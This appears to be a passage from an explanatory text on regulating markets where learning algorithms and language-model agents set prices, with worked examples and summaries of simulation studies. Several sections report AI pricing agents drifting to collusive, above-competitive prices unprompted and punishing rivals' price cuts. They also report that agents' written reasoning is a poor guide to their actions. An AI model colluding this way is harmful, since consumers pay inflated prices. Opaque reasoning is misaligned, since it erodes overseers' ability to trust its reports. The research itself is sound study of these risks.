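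The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because any improvement on the best fixed policy counts as effective learning, and the method guarantees one only in the last round. Real regulation is also far from random. The leader must still commit in advance. Otherwise it would immediately use what it learned about followers' types, and they would start hiding them again.

The taxed monopolist shows how such a promise could work for a regulator. Suppose the firm has no fixed cost and its unit cost is either 2 or 4, with equal probability. The regulator wants to maximise consumer surplus plus tax revenue. It would set a tax of 2.67 if it knew the cost was 2, and a tax of 2 if it knew the cost was 4. If it doesn't know the cost, its best tax is 2.33, at which the firm charges 7.17 if its cost is low and 8.17 if it is high. The first price therefore reveals the cost, unless the firm is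 pretending. A low-cost firm that charged 8.17 would lose 1 in each period it did so, but would gain 1.89 in each later period in which it paid a tax of 2 instead of 2.67.

If the game lasts 30 periods, the regulator can deter the firm from pretending to have a different cost by promising to keep the tax at 2.33 for the first 20 periods and to use what it has learned only in the last ten. The firm then loses 20 by pretending and gains 18.9. The regulator has to keep its promise for 19 periods after it has learned the cost, and its score in the last ten rises by only about 0.5%. If the two possible costs were 2 and 2.2, the firm would lose only 0.01 per period by pretending, and the regulator would have to wait until the final period to use what it had learned.

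## What changes when firms let learning algorithms set prices?

To act strategically, a firm has to notice that its actions today affect tomorrow's policy. Pricing software can arrive at similar behaviour by trial and error, without anyone at the firm intending it. The delays that misled regulators in earlier examples can persist even when the software changes thousands of prices a day, because the firm can still take years to learn which price is best.

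### Fast prices and slow learning

Much of the research on pricing algorithms uses Q-learning, a simple form of RL. The algorithm keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price in each situation, where the situation is usually the prices that all firms charged last period. It normally charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes tries one at random. It then moves the table entry for that price and situation part of the way, often 15%, towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of the new situation.

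In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) let several kinds of learning algorithm compete in a simulated market for identical products. Algorithms that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near competitive prices. For firms that reprice every minute, that is between ten weeks and 19 years. When both algorithms could see the rival's price and work out what every other price would have earned, they settled within 10,000 periods, or about a week.

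An algorithm that has finished exploring can also miss a change in policy. Suppose the monopolist from the earlier examples uses a simple learner that keeps one profit estimate for each whole-number price, charges the price with the highest estimate, and no longer experiments. Without a tax, it charges 6 and earns 16. Its estimates for 5 and 7 are both 15. When the regulator introduces a tax of 2 per unit, profit at 6 drops to 8 and the estimate soon falls below 15. The algorithm then tries the other prices with high estimates, each of which earns less than its estimate, and ends up at 7, the best price under the tax.

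If the regulator now removes the tax, profit at 7 rises from 9 to 15. No other price has an estimated profit above about 9, so the algorithm stays at 7 and never tries 6, which would earn 16. Prices therefore respond to the tax increase but not to the cut. Benzarti and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern with value-added tax changes, and here it appears even though the firm isn't trying to keep its price up.

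A little exploration would solve the problem, but many simulations reduce it over time. In a common setting, the algorithm tries a random price with probability e^(−t/100,000) after t periods. After a million periods, that is about once in 22,000 periods.

### Learned punishment and poor exploration

Concern about these algorithms grew after Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* in 2020. They studied two sellers of similar products, each facing logit demand and a unit cost of 1. The Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.93. Sellers using Q-learning settled on prices between these two without communicating.

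The one-period best response to a rival charging 1.93 is to undercut it. A seller that also charges 1.93 earns 0.34 per potential customer, while one that cuts its price to 1.66 earns 0.41. But if the cut leads both sellers to the Nash price, each earns only 0.22 from then on. Calvano and colleagues found that their algorithms had learned to answer price cuts with their own cuts and then gradually return to high prices. In a more recent test of this behaviour, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) found that the rival's cut was 1.3 times as large as the original, so undercutting lost money.

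Prices can also stay high because the algorithms have explored too little. Suppose a seller happens to test a price of 1.66 while its rival is testing 1.47. The seller earns 0.20, and if it does not track its rival's prices, it may conclude that 1.66 is worse than 1.93. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied algorithms that buy and sell stored electricity and use only past market prices and their own payoffs. They showed that these algorithms' seemingly collusive behaviour could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

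Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel doubt that Q-learning poses much of a cartel risk in practice. In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), they find that it can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. A regulator that relies on best responses still has a problem, because algorithms that have not yet learned to collude may not have learned to compete either.

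The right remedy depends on why prices are high. If sellers keep prices high because they fear punishment, the regulator can weaken the punishment or make high prices less profitable. If they have never properly tested lower prices, making them explore may be enough.

### A platform that decides which sellers to display

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Mibuari and colleagues, 2022), the regulator is an online marketplace. The platform cannot set prices, but it can hide any seller whose price is above a threshold. Two Q-learning sellers compete in Calvano and colleagues' market, with five possible prices instead of fifteen. The platform trains with the Stackelberg POMDP method described earlier. Sellers learn for 50,000 steps under a given rule, and the platform then scores the rule by consumer surplus over 30 steps.

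The learned rules brought consumer surplus to about 0.94 per potential customer. That is the surplus when customers see both sellers and each seller charges about 1.24, the lowest of the five prices that covers its cost. At the Nash price, surplus would be 0.72. So besides preventing collusion, the platform had in effect learned a price cap close to cost.

An older rule by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest displays only one seller, chosen by price. It did better than no rule but worse than the learned rules, partly because customers lose variety. If two sellers both charged 1.24, showing customers only one of them would cut customer surplus from 0.94 to 0.77. Brero and colleagues also let the platform learn at every step alongside the sellers, instead of in separate phases. These versions did no better than the best hand-made rule.

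A tight threshold is risky if costs change. If the sellers' cost rises to 1.38, they cannot sell at 1.24 without a loss, and a platform that hides every price above 1.24 leaves customers with nothing to buy. To prepare the platform for this, Brero and colleagues made sellers quote random prices in 40% of the scoring steps. After this training, a rule whose threshold depended on both sellers' current prices displayed more expensive sellers when costs were high and still limited collusion at the original cost. A single fixed threshold trained the same way performed very poorly at the higher costs.

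In the main experiments, the sellers stop learning and exploring while the platform scores its rule. An early version of Brero and colleagues' paper reports that the platform learned just as well when the sellers kept learning, and the final version reports similar success when sellers restart their exploration at different times. But scoring is too short for the sellers to change much. Pausing exploration probably matters more than pausing learning. With the final version's settings, sellers would still choose prices at random 61% of the time after 50,000 steps, so a real platform that scored its rule then would mostly be measuring the results of random pricing.

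Abada and Lambin also added a regulator to their market of battery operators, but accounts of its performance conflict. In the early version of their paper, Brero and colleagues wrote that the regulator in Abada and Lambin's 2020 version was itself a learning algorithm and left welfare lower than the collusion it was meant to correct. Abada and Lambin are more positive in the abstract of their March 2022 revision, where they write that a regulator may succeed by enforcing decentralised learning or by intervening adequately while the algorithms are still learning. Brero and colleagues cite this revision in their final version and drop the criticism, so the two accounts probably describe different versions of the regulator. Intervening during learning makes sense because algorithms that no longer explore may not find the better price under a new rule.

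### Taxes that follow current behaviour

A standard tax on a harmful activity equals the harm that one more unit would do at the best outcome for society. To set it, the regulator has to know that outcome. The economist William Sandholm proposed charging each participant for the harm it is doing now, and updating the charge as behaviour changes. The externality tax of Maheshwari and colleagues, described earlier, is similar, but moves only part of the way to the current externality in each round.

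Norman (2023), in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design*, applies Sandholm's taxes to two firms whose algorithms choose among pricing rules, such as "charge the high price until somebody undercuts". The algorithms use Cross learning, which makes a rule more likely in proportion to the profit it earns. If profits lie between 0 and 1, and a rule with a probability of 0.5 earns 0.4, its probability rises to

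0.4 + (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.7.

In Norman's simulated example, each firm charges either a high or a low price in each period. Any profit above 0.2 per firm comes at consumers' expense. High prices also drive some buyers away, and Norman assumes that the resulting loss to society is half the firms' combined excess profit. Each firm's tax equals its own profit plus that loss. The tax excludes the rival's profit because consumers lose whatever the rival gains.

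| Prices | Profits before tax | Loss to society | Each firm after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| One high, one low | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Both low | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

After tax, both firms have the same payoff, the negative of the loss to society. Each firm does better with the low price whatever its rival does. The tax takes all of a firm's profit and sometimes more, but the regulator could pay each firm a fixed sum without changing which price is best.

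Norman proves that the firms' behaviour gets as close as desired to the best outcome for society, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if the firms start with some chance of using every rule and learn in small enough steps. Welfare must also be concave in the probabilities of firms using each rule, which roughly means that a mixture of pricing rules is better for society than everyone using the same one. Norman considers this plausible because an algorithm may collude more easily with a copy of itself than with a different algorithm. The theorem does not cover Q-learning that keeps exploring at a constant rate, but Q-learning eventually comes close to meeting the conditions if its exploration fades.

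The regulator needs to know how every pair of rules affects profits and consumers, and how likely each firm is to use each rule, but not each firm's private reasons for preferring one rule to another. A platform could observe these effects and probabilities if sellers had to submit their pricing rules to it, as advertisers do in some online auctions, but an ordinary tax authority could not.

In the simulation, firms chose among 16 rules that respond to last period's prices. Without the tax, they almost always learned to charge the high price until one of them cut it. With the tax, the chance that both chose this rule fell to 1.2%, and the most common outcome was that both always charged the low price. Welfare in this example is not concave, so the theorem does not strictly apply and the good result is only suggestive.

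### Penalties for language-model pricing agents

Large language models can set prices without special training, so a firm can use one in a new market straight away. In the same two-seller market, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that GPT-4 agents charged more than the Nash price without being told to collude. The wording of the agents' instructions also affected their prices.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tests three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025. One set of instructions tells the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other encourages risky experiments and mentions that lower prices usually increase sales. The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 periods, with seven runs per entry.

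| | Price, cautious instructions | Price, experimental instructions | Cautious runs above Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

Without regulation, changing a few sentences in the instructions raised prices by 24%. A regulator that knew the firms' costs and demand perfectly would still have missed this. The agents with experimental instructions charged less than the Nash price, so they weren't maximising current profit either.

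The penalty equals the probability of detection, which rises with prices, multiplied by an overcharge that the firm accumulates while its price is above the Nash level. It draws on Joseph Harrington's model of cartels, in which a fixed fine does not change the long-run cartel price but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. A flat profit tax, like the fixed fine, does not lower the price. Garra did not tell the agents the formula, and they saw only their reduced profits. Their written plans show no clear sign that they recognised a regulator, yet they cut their prices almost to the Nash level.

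To calculate the penalty, though, the regulator has to know the Nash and monopoly prices, and therefore costs and demand. The extra seller requires less information once it is in place, but the regulator has to find a real business willing to sell at random prices. The extra seller draws its prices from around 1.47, and adding it lowers the Nash price for the other two firms from 1.47 to about 1.38, so some of its effect is ordinary competition. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because it is based on a single model with only seven runs per entry.

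### High prices that nobody enforces

Tran and Yu test whether agents that charge high prices would punish a rival for undercutting them. They copy a running simulation, force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compare the other seller's next prices with those in the original. A seller that only maximises current profit would also respond, lowering its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the rival's cut. They therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this and the forced cut is unprofitable.

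They first trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals:

- **A copy of itself.** The model learned to charge its cost plus half a unit, close to the Nash price, and ignored its rival.
- **A rival that copied its last price.** It learned to charge high prices, but never to punish. When two copies met, each charged twice its cost and did not react if the other undercut it.
- **A rival that often undercut it.** It learned to match price cuts. Two copies again charged twice their cost, but this time a 10% cut by one led to an equal cut by the other. In four of nine training runs this was enough to enforce the high price.

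The second and third pairs earned almost the same profit, about 1.5 times the Nash level. A regulator that looked only at prices and profits could not tell them apart. A seller that undercut by 10% gained 0.39 of a period's Nash profit in the second pair and lost 0.18 in the third. Enforcement was weak even in the third pair, where cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

These habits would also lead to different prices under a tax. A tax of 0.5 per unit raises the Nash price from 1.47 to 1.90. If the software counted the tax as a cost, the agents that add half a unit would charge 2, and those that double their cost would charge 3. Tran and Yu tested for such rules by multiplying all amounts in the market by ten. Agents trained against a copy of themselves still added only half a unit, and an agent trained against the rival that copied its price still doubled its cost. The habit was less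 reliable in agents trained against the undercutting rival, where two of the seven pairs that had kept prices high no longer did so.

Most language models that set prices from instructions alone did not enforce high prices. Of the nine that Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. The agents' written responses were a poor guide to their behaviour, since some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate. Newer models may behave differently, so a regulator would have to repeat such tests whenever firms changed their software.

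### What the agents see

The information a firm gives its software can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using language models in a market for identical products, where the cheapest seller takes all the customers. Some agents received the full price history, including their rival's prices, and chose a price every period. Others received only a summary of their own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, set the probabilities the software used to draw prices.

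Consumers received 15% of the total gain from trade when two agents of the first kind competed, and 95% when two of the second kind did. Separate tests in a market with differentiated products show that the information available to the agents caused most of the difference. Replacing exact prices with probabilities left prices at about the monopoly level, but hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the excess over the Nash price.

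The effect of banning pricing software from using rivals' prices depends on which agents compete. In one run, an agent that read full histories faced one that chose probabilities every period. When each could see the other's price, they settled at almost exactly the highest price allowed, 0.36. When the second agent could not see the first's price, the average price fell to 0.26, still far above the competitive level of about 0.11. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The second agent earned 71% of the profit, despite having less information.

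Language-model agents also do well against slower learners. Those that updated every 25 periods earned 71–72% of industry profit over 2,000 periods against four standard algorithms, mainly by undercutting them. This gives firms a reason to adopt such agents even where they lower prices. But one algorithm that could see its rival's prices kept its own just below a language-model agent's and earned 71% of the profit.

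### When a firm gains by learning slowly

A firm may choose software that learns slowly. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that choose their algorithms' learning rates before competition begins. Each algorithm gradually shifts from a high price to a low one, because the low price always earns more in the current period. But the firms care about their total discounted profit over time.

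In their example, both firms earn 8 per period at the high price and −1 at the low price. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other earns −3. Undercutting a rival at the high price therefore gains a firm 1, while matching a rival at the low price saves it 2. As one firm charges the low price more often, its rival gains more from doing the same and learns to do so faster. A firm that learns too quickly therefore shortens the period in which its rival charges the high price.

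Suppose that both firms start by charging the high price 90% of the time and discount future profit at a rate of 1 per unit of time. If the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm does best with a rate of about 0.91. When both firms choose their rates, the equilibrium rate, calculated numerically, is about 0.48. The market then takes 2.5 units of time to reach the low price, compared with 1.2 if both had a rate of 1. Equilibrium rates are proportional to the discount rate, so patient firms choose slower algorithms. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the market in this example would take 25 years to reach the low price.

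The result reverses if a firm gains more by undercutting a high-price rival than by matching a low-price one. One firm's price cuts then slow its rival's learning, and both firms want the fastest algorithm available. In both cases the market eventually reaches the competitive price, so a regulator that checked only the final price would approve all the algorithms.

### Relative speed and effective leadership

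How fast each side adapts also affects the game between the regulator and the firm. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker and the people it makes decisions about, who adapt to each other over time, and shows that their relative speed determines the order of play. If the decision-maker updates much more slowly than the people do, it acts as the leader, because they have responded to its latest choice by the time it judges that choice. If it updates much faster, it acts as the follower.

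The regulator described earlier collects a tax of t per unit from the monopolist but bears a cost of t²/2, so its score is tq − t²/2 when the firm sells q units. A slow regulator tries different taxes, waits for the firm to adjust to each, and keeps the one that gives it the highest score, which is 2.

A fast regulator resets the tax to its best level whenever sales change, which here means setting t equal to q. Suppose the firm learns slowly by trying different quantities. By the time it judges a quantity, the tax has adjusted, so its profit from selling q units is (8 − 2q)q. It therefore settles at 2 units. The firm doesn't need to understand the regulator or plan ahead, because its profit figures already include the effect of the regulator's response.

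| Who leads in effect | Tax | Units sold | Regulator's score | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, because it learns slowly | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Neither | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.56 | 7.1 |
| Firm, because it learns slowly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

In this market, both sides do best when the regulator leads. Zrnic and colleagues give examples where both prefer the opposite order, so a faster regulator is not always worse.

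A regulator that updates slowly acts as a leader only if it learns from results that include the firm's response. The two-timescale theorems described earlier give conditions under which such learning converges. If the regulator updates slowly but keeps treating sales as fixed, it still ends up at 2.67.

Whether a firm follows the regulator depends on how fast each side learns, not on how often each one acts. If a firm reprices every minute but its algorithm needs 10 million periods to learn, a regulator that changes its tax every month will do so more than 200 times before the algorithm has learned. The firm could then end up leading instead, or it could fail to settle because each tax change alters what its algorithm has to learn.

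### Which parts of the best-response assumption become more realistic

Software should make firms more likely to know the rule and act on it. Texas power companies neglected an hourly auction partly because trading desks were expensive, and supermarket chains have tens of thousands of prices to manage. A program can do both jobs cheaply. If the firm enters the tax schedule and has a good estimate of demand, the program can compare after-tax profit at every price. Firm A would then find the distant price of 3.25.

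This advantage depends on how the firm uses the software. An algorithm that receives data only on its own profit has to adjust to the tax by trial and error, and may respond to a tax cut late or never.

The assumption that firms maximise current profit is less realistic when algorithms set prices. Q-learning usually gives weight to future profit, and firms normally instruct language models to maximise long-run profit. The regulator should therefore expect firms to anticipate each other's reactions, and possibly the regulator's. Some agents follow a simple markup rule and don't maximise profit over any period.

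Whether firms finish adjusting their prices depends mainly on what their algorithms can observe. Software that can calculate the profit from every price may settle within days, so firms using it would fit the best-response assumption better than most human managers do. But if the software learns only from its own sales, it may still be adjusting after the regulator has changed its policy many times.

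A regulator with access to a firm's pricing software could copy it, run the copy under a proposed tax and measure the response instead of assuming one, which it could not do with a human pricing manager. The regulator would have to test the software after further training as well as in its current state, because a response learned in one situation may not carry over to another. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into an agent's training, the agent learned to start them, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those in which the price wars had been forced.
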